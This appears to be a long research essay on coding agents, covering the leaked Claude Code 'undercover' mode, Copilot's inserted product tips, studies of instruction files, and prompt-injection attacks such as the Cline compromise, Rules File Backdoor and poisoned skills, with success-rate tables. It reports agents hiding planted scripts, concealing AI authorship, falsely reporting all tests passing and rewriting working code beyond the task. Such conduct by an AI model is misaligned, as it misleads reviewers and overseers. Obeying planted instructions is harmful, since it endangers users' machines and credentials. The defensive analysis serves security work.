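On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, which included a mode that conceals the agent's role in code changes. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a debugging file had gone out with a routine update. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* quotes the mode's instructions, which begin "You are operating UNDERCOVER", forbid any internal Anthropic information in commit messages, and end "Do not blow your cover." *Inside Claude Code*, from the training company DeepLearning.AI, says the mode lets the agent commit to public repositories without a signature or other sign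 of its involvement.

According to *La fuite du code source de Claude Code révèle les plans d'Anthropic*, a French account of the leak, the mode switches on when Anthropic's own employees, not customers, use Claude Code in public or open-source repositories. Its instructions forbid the model to mention, among other things, the internal code names of models. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release, which doesn't explain the mode.

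Keeping unreleased products secret is a normal reason for a rule about commit messages, but it doesn't require hiding that an AI wrote the code, since a plain credit to Claude Code would reveal no code name. If a project asks contributors to declare AI assistance, the maintainers who receive the change depend on the employee to declare it, because the agent won't. If a maintainer asked in a comment whether an AI was replying, the instruction "Do not blow your cover" would conflict with the rule in Claude's constitution against denying being an AI.

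### Product tips in pull requests

In March 2026, a colleague of the programmer Zach Manson asked GitHub Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people review before it becomes part of a project. Copilot corrected the typo and also added a line to the pull request's description recommending Raycast, another company's productivity tool, as a way to start Copilot tasks. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that a search for the added phrase found more than 11,000 instances.

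GitHub, which Microsoft owns, switched the product tips off. Martin Woodward, its vice president of developer relations, wrote on X that it did so because of the feedback and that the behavior had become "icky". He also said that GitHub carries no advertisements and plans none, and that "a programming logic issue" had put a Copilot tip in the wrong place. In a fuller version of that statement, published in TechRadar's *'This is horrific'* (2026), he described the tip as one of a set meant to show people new ways to use the agent.

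The tips can be both a bug and a feature withdrawn after complaints, although Windows Central noticed the difference in tone between the two descriptions. Copilot had been adding tips to pull requests it created, and heise online reports that they also appeared in pull requests it had only edited. Parmar (2026), writing for Windows Latest, connects the error with a new feature that lets people call Copilot into an existing pull request. So GitHub seems to have intended the tips but not their appearance in other people's work. Most readers would probably call a tip for another company's product an advertisement, though that depends on the definition.

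The raw text contained the marker "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS", which suggests that ordinary software inserted the tips, possibly without any instruction to the model. If so, publishing the system prompt wouldn't have revealed them, but otherwise it makes little difference to the engineer. A pull request carries its author's name, so colleagues reading the description could reasonably have thought that the author was recommending Raycast.

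### Restricting the agent or misleading the engineer

A tool maker's instructions outrank the user's, so the published principles need to limit what those instructions can do. Anthropic's constitution lets an operator, such as a tool maker, restrict the model but not turn it against its users.

OpenAI also promises that in its first-party products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. It commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit the user.

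OpenAI's promise on objectivity should cover Codex, which is also a first-party product. But the promise mentions system messages, whereas OpenAI describes the creature rule as part of the developer prompt. It would be odd to keep the promise in one and break it in the other, but the wording allows it. The word "intentionally" also excludes mistakes such as Anthropic's word limits, which unintentionally reduced quality. And the promise binds only OpenAI, so another company can build a coding agent on an OpenAI model without having promised anything.

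For those companies, objectivity and truthfulness are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI argues that this requirement keeps such a change transparent. That works when the user gives the instruction, but not when a tool maker gives it to the model in a prompt that engineers can't read.

The following invented rules show how the principles would apply if the shop's engineer couldn't see the tool maker's prompt:

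| Rule in the prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Don't edit deployment scripts. | A legitimate restriction, as long as the agent tells the engineer that it won't edit them |
| Don't edit deployment scripts, and report that they needed no changes. | Turns the agent against the engineer, who may release broken software |
| Leave failed tests out of the final report. | Also turns it against the engineer, even if the code is good |
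| When a task needs hosting, recommend our own service. | Against OpenAI's commitment in its own products if it biases the advice; less clear for other companies |

The first two rules restrict the agent in the same way, but only the second misleads the engineer. A tool maker can therefore keep even the wording of a rule private without deceiving anyone about the work.

### Whether tool makers should publish their rules

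Tool makers have some good reasons to keep prompts private. Abusers could learn what to avoid from a rule that describes how a product detects abuse. Prompts contain work that competitors would like to copy, and Axios notes that the Claude Code leak gave them a detailed list of unreleased features. A company that wants its product to behave consistently may also worry that engineers will edit published rules and report the results as faults.

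The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker than it seems, because competitors can read Claude Code's prompts with a proxy, as Willison can. Secrecy mainly keeps the text from ordinary engineers who don't go to that trouble. Consistency doesn't require secrecy either, because everyone gets Codex's standard instructions unless they deliberately change them. Safety is the best reason for withholding particular lines, such as the signs a product uses to spot resellers, but few rules in a coding prompt are of that kind.

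Willison thinks the main reason to publish system prompts is that they are the real documentation of what a tool can do. In its case for a public Model Spec, OpenAI gives another reason, that people need a statement of the intended behavior to tell a bug from a feature. The argument over Copilot's tips was partly about whether they were a bug or a feature. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that if a company publishes benchmark scores obtained with one system prompt and then changes the prompt, customers are no longer using what it measured. The commenter wanted users at least to know when that happens.

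Publishing the prompt might not have helped anyone find the problem with the word limits sooner, since Anthropic had the full text and weeks of tests and still missed it. But engineers would have seen a new line on April 16, and some would have tried working without it. With even a dated notice that the prompt had changed, they would have known where to look. The controls Anthropic promised include better internal review and a new account on X for explaining product decisions, but not publication of the prompt or a notice of each change. When Willison asked in July for the Claude Code prompts to be published, Wu said she would write it down as a feature request.

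## What project instruction files do, and what happens when they are outdated

Anyone who works on a project can open its instruction file, change a line or try working without it, whereas engineers need a proxy to read Claude Code's system prompt. Several researchers have run agents on identical tasks with and without an instruction file. They found that the file changes how an agent works more than whether it succeeds. Agents also tend to keep following an instruction after a code change has made it wrong.

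### What the files contain

*Agent READMEs* found that testing was the most common topic in project instruction files. It appeared in 75.9% of those surveyed, slightly more than implementation details or architecture. Most files are short, with a median of 485 words for CLAUDE.md and about 336 for AGENTS.md, but length varies widely. One Python library's file has 21 lines on commands, style and folders, while another project's has 329 lines in 74 sections.

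The surveyed maintainers revised their files in short bursts, usually adding a little text and seldom deleting any. Companies may revise theirs less. Xu and Wu cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who studied 441 company repositories and found that teams never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them. The survey covered only public repositories with at least five stars and contributions from agents, so its maintainers were probably more attentive.

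An instruction file can become outdated if nobody edits it when the code changes, or if people add new lines without removing old ones. Treude and Baltes ran a consistency checker on 356 public repositories, and in 23.0% of them it flagged instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. The share with some outdated line may well be higher, because this kind of checker can't detect that an instruction such as "use print()" is wrong while print() still exists.

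Instruction files also go out of date in large, active projects. Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the interface library React, but for another 13 days a skill file in its repository still listed version 18 and included advice to skip version 19 patterns. An instruction to update a document stayed in an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository for 24 days after someone deleted the document.

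### Whether the files help agents finish tasks

The largest of these tests is *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026). They built CTXBench, a benchmark of 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose maintainers had already committed an instruction file. Each agent attempted each task with no file, with the maintainers' file, and with a file generated by the agent's own setup command. The team also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of issues from popular projects.

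The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a Qwen3 model. A task counted as solved if every test passed. The table gives averages over the four agents, compared with runs without a file. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect on success.

| File | Tasks | Change in success | p-value | Extra steps | Extra cost |
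|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 | 2.45 | 20% |
| Generated, CTXBench | 138 | −2% | 0.37 | 3.92 | 23% |
| Maintainers', CTXBench | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | 3.34 | 19% |

None of the changes in task success is distinguishable from chance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites the study as showing that project instruction files tend to reduce task success, but the study's current text doesn't support that. However, files written by maintainers did better than generated ones (p = 0.038), which is a reason not to commit whatever the setup command produces.

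The extra cost is better established. The paper's text gives 19% as the largest cost increase from maintainers' files for any agent, but 19% is the average increase in its own cost figures. For GPT-5.2, the cost of a task rose by 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54.

The files did change how agents worked. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code when a file was present. But the repository overviews that most of the files contained didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

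The study's design may have hidden some of the benefit of instruction files. A coding agent rewrote each issue as a detailed specification, which may have included information that an engineer's short request would leave out and the instruction file would have to supply. Models also know Python and its tools well, so the files may have had less to add.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The test used 17 tasks from three Python repositories, 15 of which were run with both agents, and repeated each task three times per condition, for 288 usable runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of tasks with no file and 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt. Codex solved 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. In a third condition, where the agents could open wiki pages when they needed them, Claude Code solved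 55.6% and Codex 52.9%.

This test could easily have missed a useful effect. According to Khatri's own simulation, it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The individual failures are more informative than the averages. Khatri examined cases in which the agent's code failed only a few tests, and none of them was caused by a missing fact that an AGENTS.md file could have supplied. In one case, the task needed code that refreshed a login token before it expired, but the agent chose the wrong design and wrote code that retried after a failure. When Khatri reran the two most promising cases, adding the file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

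### Why one study found savings and another found costs

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small pull requests from ten repositories. With the AGENTS.md present, median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell by 16.58%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

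Khatri suggests that such studies disagree because they used different agents. Only a borderline task can reveal whether a file helps, and six of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted were borderline for only one of them. This reasoning is sound, but Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude-based, when three of the four ran OpenAI or Qwen models. The studies also don't disagree about task success, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure it.

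The content of the files probably explains part of the disagreement about time and cost. An instruction to test thoroughly makes a run longer, while a warning that tests are slow can make it shorter. In one of Khatri's repositories, the instruction file includes a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner, but this result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact. Task size may also matter, because Lulla and colleagues excluded any change of more than 100 lines, while the original changes in CTXBench averaged 119 lines.

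An instruction file should help most when it contains something the agent can't find out for itself. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* by inventing four software libraries and asking models to update code for a new version of each. Without access to any files, the models met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 attempts. With the change log and the old source code in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 attempts. In an ordinary repository, the agent can read the code, so a file that describes the code mostly repeats what the agent can already find.

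Adding more kinds of information to an instruction file doesn't reliably improve the code an agent writes. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, such as an overview, descriptions of functions and testing advice. Agents rebuilt five small Python libraries using only an AGENTS.md file. Including all five kinds didn't reliably produce better code, and the most useful kind differed between the two models. Rebuilding a library from a description is unusual work, so the best combination for everyday changes could be different.

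### What passing tests leave out

A style rule, such as one that requires logging messages instead of printing them, could work perfectly without changing an agent's success rate, because code that does either can pass the same tests.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured style directly by setting agents to work in a project whose code followed ten good conventions, such as storing money as integer cents and giving every timestamp a time zone. Agents chose the better form in all 1,125 scored decisions when they had a written standard that agreed with the code, compared with 33% of 1,065 decisions when they had only the code. This is the strongest evidence in favour of instruction files, and a benchmark that counts passing tests could miss this difference entirely.

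Safety rules are harder to assess because the failures they prevent are rare. Suppose an agent would leak a secret in an average of one in 1,000 tasks without a rule, and the rule prevents this completely. In 138 tasks without the rule, there is an 87% chance of seeing no leak.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three agents with their permission prompts off and exposed them to temptations such as a forbidden web address and a destructive shortcut. In 90 steps with a filter in place to block forbidden requests, agents tried to make such requests five times, three times without a 278-word rules file and twice with it. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made the agents safer.

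Dhuri's other tests show that an accurate file can still worsen an agent's performance. The rules told agents to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request and not act on it twice. They also told agents to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for these keys. Three of the four agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex CLI, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

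In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI failed more than half of the hidden tests but reported the work complete with all tests passing. Its own tests had passed. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the two rules, and a reviewer might well want such a key on a refund endpoint. Dhuri also ran each combination only once, so it isn't clear how often Codex would make the same choice.

### What agents do when the file is outdated

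In a third condition, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents an outdated standard that required the worse form of each convention while the code still used the better one. Agents chose the better form in none of 1,195 decisions, compared with 33% when they had no standard. The researchers recommend deleting an outdated file rather than leaving it in place, though their figures suggest that correcting it would be far better than either.

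Xu and Wu studied the same problem with the instruction files that Claude Code and Codex CLI load automatically. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, tests that already passed, and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as print or logging. The existing code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file required the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the file required one convention in some projects and the opposite one in others, so a model's bias toward one convention couldn't explain the result.

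Claude Code ran with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user-level instruction file and twice without, for 320 runs in all. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

Without that sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code. The results for each agent were as follows:

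| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault. An engineer who reads such a reply can at least correct the file. Codex CLI usually followed the file without mentioning the conflict, so only a reviewer who knew the project's conventions would have noticed it.

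In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Xu and Wu then restored the project's original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one run, the agent had replaced a defined set of column names with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import the original set.

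### Why the file prevails over the code

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives in a user message and the code only as tool output. They correctly predicted that agents would follow an outdated file even after noticing that it conflicted with the code, and that telling them to prefer the code would reverse this.

But these results could have other explanations. A person who reads "use print()" might also use print, because the line is a direct order and the code contains no order to do otherwise. Isolating the effect of the message's role would require delivering the same outdated line once as an instruction and once as tool output.

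Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment comes close to the second half of that test. Their standard was in STYLE.md, an ordinary workspace file that agents had to open with a tool, so it had the same low rank as the code. Agents still followed it over contradictory code in all 39 trials of the main experiment, which means the role of the message can't be the whole explanation.

But the tasks did tell agents to reread the standard, which may have given it the authority of the request. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the hierarchy still matters in this indirect way or the imperative wording is enough by itself.

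The exceptions in Xu and Wu's results also suggest that rank isn't the only thing that affects whether a model follows the file. For choices about money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time, although the file arrived in the same message as always. The stakes, or the need for new code to fit with the old, seem to have affected its choices. In the shop, Claude Code would therefore be less likely than Codex to send 19.99 to a function that expects cents.

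### When the file is right and the code is old

In all of Xu and Wu's projects the outdated part was the file, but during a migration it is the code. Suppose the shop's maintainers decide to use integer cents everywhere. They update the root file first and plan to convert the older modules over several months. An agent then finds a file that requires one convention and code that mostly uses another, just as it would if the file were outdated.

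Here the extra sentence would probably lead the agent to wrongly write more code with decimals, which somebody would later have to convert. If Xu and Wu's rates carried over, the share of choices that followed the old code would rise from 4.2% to 91.4%. A real migration may offer clues that the test projects lacked, such as a few converted modules or a recent commit to the instruction file. The agent would also report the conflict, giving the reviewer a chance to catch the mistake.

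The sentence could also weaken security rules. A file might require parameterised queries, which stop a customer's input from running as a database command, while old modules still paste the input straight into the query. An agent that follows the existing code would copy the vulnerability. The sentence also gives more authority to code that an outsider may have written.

Xu and Wu suggest that tool makers put this rule in the system prompt so that everybody gets it. That would help teams with neglected files, but it would also apply to every team mid-migration and take precedence over the file where its maintainers had described the new convention. It seems safer to leave the choice to each project.

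Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is much less risky than ordering it to follow the code. Xu and Wu tested the two only together, so the request may not work as well alone. If it did, Codex CLI would report conflicts instead of silently passing over them, and a migration could continue. An engineer who is present could also have the agent stop and ask whether the instructions or the code are current, which wasn't possible in Xu and Wu's unattended runs.

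### Keeping a file accurate

Much of the trouble comes from descriptions that maintainers have written as commands. "Use print() for progress messages" sounds like an order, but it records how the code worked on the day somebody wrote it. Xu and Wu recommend that models learn to check descriptions against the code while still obeying rules. Maintainers can make this easier now by putting the two under separate headings. In the shop's file, the difference would look like this:

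| Line | Type | If the code disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "Never commit secrets." | Command | Fix the code |
| "payments/charge.py handles all charges." | Description | Find out which is current, then probably fix the line |
| "New code uses cents. Leave older decimal modules alone until we convert them. Review on 1 March." | Temporary command | Expect this until the migration ends |

With these headings, an engineer could apply the extra sentence only to descriptions, so commands would still apply where older code doesn't follow them. Nobody has tested this version, but it avoids the problem with migrations.

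Each file also needs an owner who approves changes to it, as Claude Code's system prompt now has. The owner's most useful rule is that anyone who changes a convention in the code must update the file in the same pull request. Anthropic advises engineers to review their files periodically, but a review every three months would leave an outdated line in place for six weeks on average. The outdated lines at Supabase and OpenAI lasted 13 and 24 days, so a quarterly review would probably have missed both. Review dates suit temporary lines better, because no single code change triggers their removal.

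Software can do some of the work of keeping instruction files current. A checker can find references to files that no longer exist, and a linter, a program that enforces style rules, can reject print() wherever the project uses logging. Once the linter enforces a convention, maintainers can often delete the instruction about it. They will have to do this deliberately, since the surveyed files mostly grew.

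## Instructions planted by outsiders

An agent that follows an outdated instruction file may also follow one that an attacker has changed. *Takedown* (2025) examined a range of coding agents and found at least one way for an outsider to plant instructions in each of them. These instructions can arrive in project instruction files, in the descriptions and contents of add-on tools and skills, or in ordinary tool output, such as bug reports, web pages and the files of a dependency (outside software that the project uses).

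### Why the route matters

In the shop example, the root file's ban outranks the comment in charge.py with the instruction to commit the payment password, so a model that correctly ranks its sources will ignore the comment. But if an outsider gets the same instruction into shop/payments/AGENTS.md and the engineer starts Codex in that folder, Codex sends the instruction and the ban in the same user message, so the two rank equally.

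Many planted instructions add a step, such as uploading a backup, to the engineer's request without contradicting any written rule. An instruction hierarchy only resolves conflicts, so a model can rank its sources perfectly and still carry out the extra step. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, agents usually followed a project file over a skill when the two conflicted, but that doesn't protect against a skill that conflicts with no other instruction.

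*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defences look for instructions inside data. A skill consists entirely of instructions, so the model has to work out which ones are harmful. That can depend on facts outside the file. For example, a skill might tell the agent to upload each finished document to a server, which is sensible if the company runs the server but theft if a stranger does. A skill's short description can carry more authority than its contents, because the harness puts it in the system prompt, above the engineer's request.

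### Bug reports, documentation and error messages

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, planted identical text in different parts of a project to see how much the location mattered. They built ten long coding tasks out of existing benchmark tasks and chose seven harmful goals. A program checked whether the agent had carried out each goal, and the researchers counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted text. These are GPT-5.4's rates for four of the goals:

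| Location of the text | List every file for later collection | Add an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Write a biased selection function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |

GPT-5.4 obeyed text in the README and the TODO file 2.6 times as often, on average, as text in the code, although all of these are ordinary tool output. The test may explain part of this difference, because every task began by telling the agent to look through the project's setup instructions and documentation. That may have given those files some of the engineer's authority. The tool description in the test belonged to the tool that runs commands, which a coding agent uses constantly, so the description of a rarely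 used add-on might have less influence.

Coding agents can be more likely to follow planted instructions in messages that appear while software is running than in files. *CARI* (2026) compared three kinds of tool output on three security-sensitive actions. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attack in 8.9% of cases when the instructions were in a static file, 35.6% when they were in a log, and 93.3% when they were in diagnostic feedback. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. This is probably because agents read error messages to find out what to do next.

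An attack can also leave nothing suspicious in the repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the setup instructions looked normal and the harmful code arrived from elsewhere only when the agent ran those instructions. Neither a human reviewer nor the agent could have found that code by reading the files.

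### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, used an AI agent to sort issues filed on its GitHub repository. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) disclosed that between December 21, 2025 and February 9, 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have reached the credentials Cline used to publish its software by planting an instruction in an issue. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the agent had permission to run commands and edit files, although its job was to sort issues.

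On February 17, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) confirms this and reports that the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

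The unauthorised release is certain and the flaw is well documented. The attacker probably used the flaw to steal the credential, by injecting a prompt into an issue title, but this is unproven. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of the repository. The blog post that LWN quotes nevertheless presents the method as fact.

Cline has since removed the sorting agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline also revoked the credential and changed its release process so that the build system proves its identity instead of relying on such a credential.

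### The Rules File Backdoor

The best-known attack on instruction files is the Rules File Backdoor, a demonstration that the security company Pillar Security published in March 2025. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how the researchers wrote a rule file for Cursor that appeared to contain ordinary advice about web pages. The file also contained instructions in Unicode characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can read.

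When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it added a script from a site under the attacker's control. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and contained an instruction not to mention it, and the agent did not mention it in its reply. The same method worked on GitHub Copilot. Karliner shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

Reviewers had little chance of catching the planted instructions because the characters were invisible in both editors and GitHub's pull request view, and people tended to treat rule files as harmless configuration. Once a team merged such a file, it affected every member's sessions, and it often remained when somebody copied the repository to start a new project.

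Pillar told Cursor about the problem on February 26, 2025. Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained that position two days later after seeing a fuller demonstration. On March 12, GitHub likewise said that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. These replies are less convincing because users could not see what they were reviewing.

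Since May 1, 2025, GitHub's website has displayed a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text, and its announcement of the change cited Pillar's research (GitHub, 2025). Pillar's timeline lists no later change by Cursor. Claude Code closes a different hiding place by removing most HTML comments, which don't appear when a website displays the file as a formatted page.

### Planted instruction files in 2026

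An attacker usually needs some way to change the instruction file. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Outside text rarely led an agent to rewrite its instruction files. But harmful instructions already in those files could affect both the current session and later ones, at rates that varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

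Ordinary software can also plant instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious dependency detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions to slow the program down and leave this out of the pull request summary. OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't add much risk, since anyone who controls a dependency can already run code. That is largely right about damage to the machine. But the file also gets the agent to hide the change from the reviewer, which a dependency can't easily do alone.

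An attacker can poison a shared rule file before the team copies it. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added text to otherwise useful rule files so that agents would install an attacker's package instead of the legitimate one. They used a program to improve the text over many attempts and report high success rates across several models and agents.

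Subtler goals seem harder to achieve. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. They gave 36 C and C++ tasks to the agents Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, with two open-weight models. Each task ran once without a file, once with a mild version and once with a forceful one. With a file, the share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Across 204 comparisons, the result was secure only without the file in 15 cases and only with it in another 15.

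This result is surprising because agents in Xu and Wu's experiment usually followed the outdated file. But those files contained specific instructions, whereas a model given a general argument against safety checks still has to decide which checks to drop. The study also ran each task only once, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The agents differed more in what they told the engineer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out certain checks because of instructions in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could crash the program. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning. It called the file an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions, but named the file in only four of those sessions' final messages. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code. Security was worse than in the run without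 a file in three of the 18 sessions, and better in two.

### Skills and tool descriptions

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of these tests on skills. The researchers had Claude Code write attacks into 71 existing skills, producing 879 test cases with harms ranging from data theft to hidden access. Most attacks were designed to cause harm in the first session that used the skill. In 192 cases, the skill was designed to alter its own files first and cause harm only in a later session. A program checked whether the harm occurred. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, for skills not designed to alter their files, how often the agent explicitly refused.

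| Agent and model | Unchanging skill | Skill that alters itself | Refusals, unchanging skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 0.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 4.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 2.8% |

Even the best row is less reassuring than it looks, because in many failed attacks the agent never used the poisoned file. When Opus 4.7 did use it, the attack succeeded about 41% of the time for both kinds of skill. An engineer might not notice a successful attack, because on average the agents also completed the requested task in 48.1% of the successful attacks with unchanging skills.

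Agents are especially vulnerable to attacks hidden in scripts. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, attacks whose harmfulness depended on the circumstances succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a separate script, compared with 53.8% when it was in the skill's text. The model often ran the script without reading it.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they controlled the skill's description. For three models, the average share of planted instructions that the agent carried out rose from 38.7% to 52.8%, according to the study's table, though its text gives a smaller increase of 10.6 points.

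### Whether newer models do better

Some newer models do much better on ordinary files. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, the attack succeeded in 12.2% of cases against GPT-5.4, 0.6% against GPT-5.6, and none against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. A recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance, since Grok 4.6, from August 2026, still failed in 14.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 67.0%.

These figures come from one fixed piece of text, and real attackers can revise theirs. In a separate set of office-style tasks, three standard attacks all failed against GPT-5.4. The researchers also trained a model to write attacks, using only the much older GPT-4o as the target. Its attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 cases.

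Attackers can also try many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in coding and other settings. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

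Sonnet 5 resisted the fixed text completely, but the AI Now Institute fooled it in July 2026. The same demonstration, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, also worked on Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers asked each agent to check an outside project for security problems, in a mode where the tool runs commands it classifies as safe without asking the user. The project's documentation made a harmful script look like a routine part of that check.

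The improvement is smaller with skills. The attack success rate for unchanging skills fell by only five points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 did far better than Sonnet 4.6, but it belongs to a larger class of model, so the difference isn't purely due to generation. Nobody seems to have run the same skill tests on GPT-5.6 or the Claude 5 models.

### Defences and their gaps

An engineer can stop an attack most easily before the agent loads the repository. Claude Code shows a prompt about whether to trust a folder the first time someone starts it there. The prompt is useful for an unfamiliar download, but the engineer may have to answer before reading the files, and the answer also covers later changes. If the shop's engineer trusted the repository in January, the prompt won't appear again when a pull request changes AGENTS.md in March.

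Asking the engineer to approve each action has a similar weakness if the engineer can make an approval permanent. In an earlier experiment, described in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko chose "do not ask again" at every request, and Claude Code uploaded their presentation to an outside server.

The maintainers need changes in March to be reviewed. GitHub lets them require approval from a named code owner for particular files, and Karliner recommends checking instruction files as strictly as executable code. The approval requirement has to cover every filename that the team's agents load, both at the root and in subfolders, and any skills in the repository. It can't cover text that never goes through a pull request, such as a file that a dependency writes during setup or a skill on one engineer's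 machine.

Reviewers also miss attacks written in visible text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a study in which 15 people each checked three README files for anything unusual. None identified the malicious instructions, which agents followed in up to 85% of tests. A code owner who knows what to look for might do better, but the harmful step looked like normal setup.

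Displaying hidden characters exposes the text that the Rules File Backdoor made invisible. GitHub's warning about such characters appears only on its website, and somebody still has to act on it. Some of these characters have legitimate uses in emoji and in several languages, so a blanket ban would cause trouble in ordinary files. A project that writes its instruction files in English could use an automatic check to reject the characters in those files. Neither measure helps against harmful instructions in visible text.

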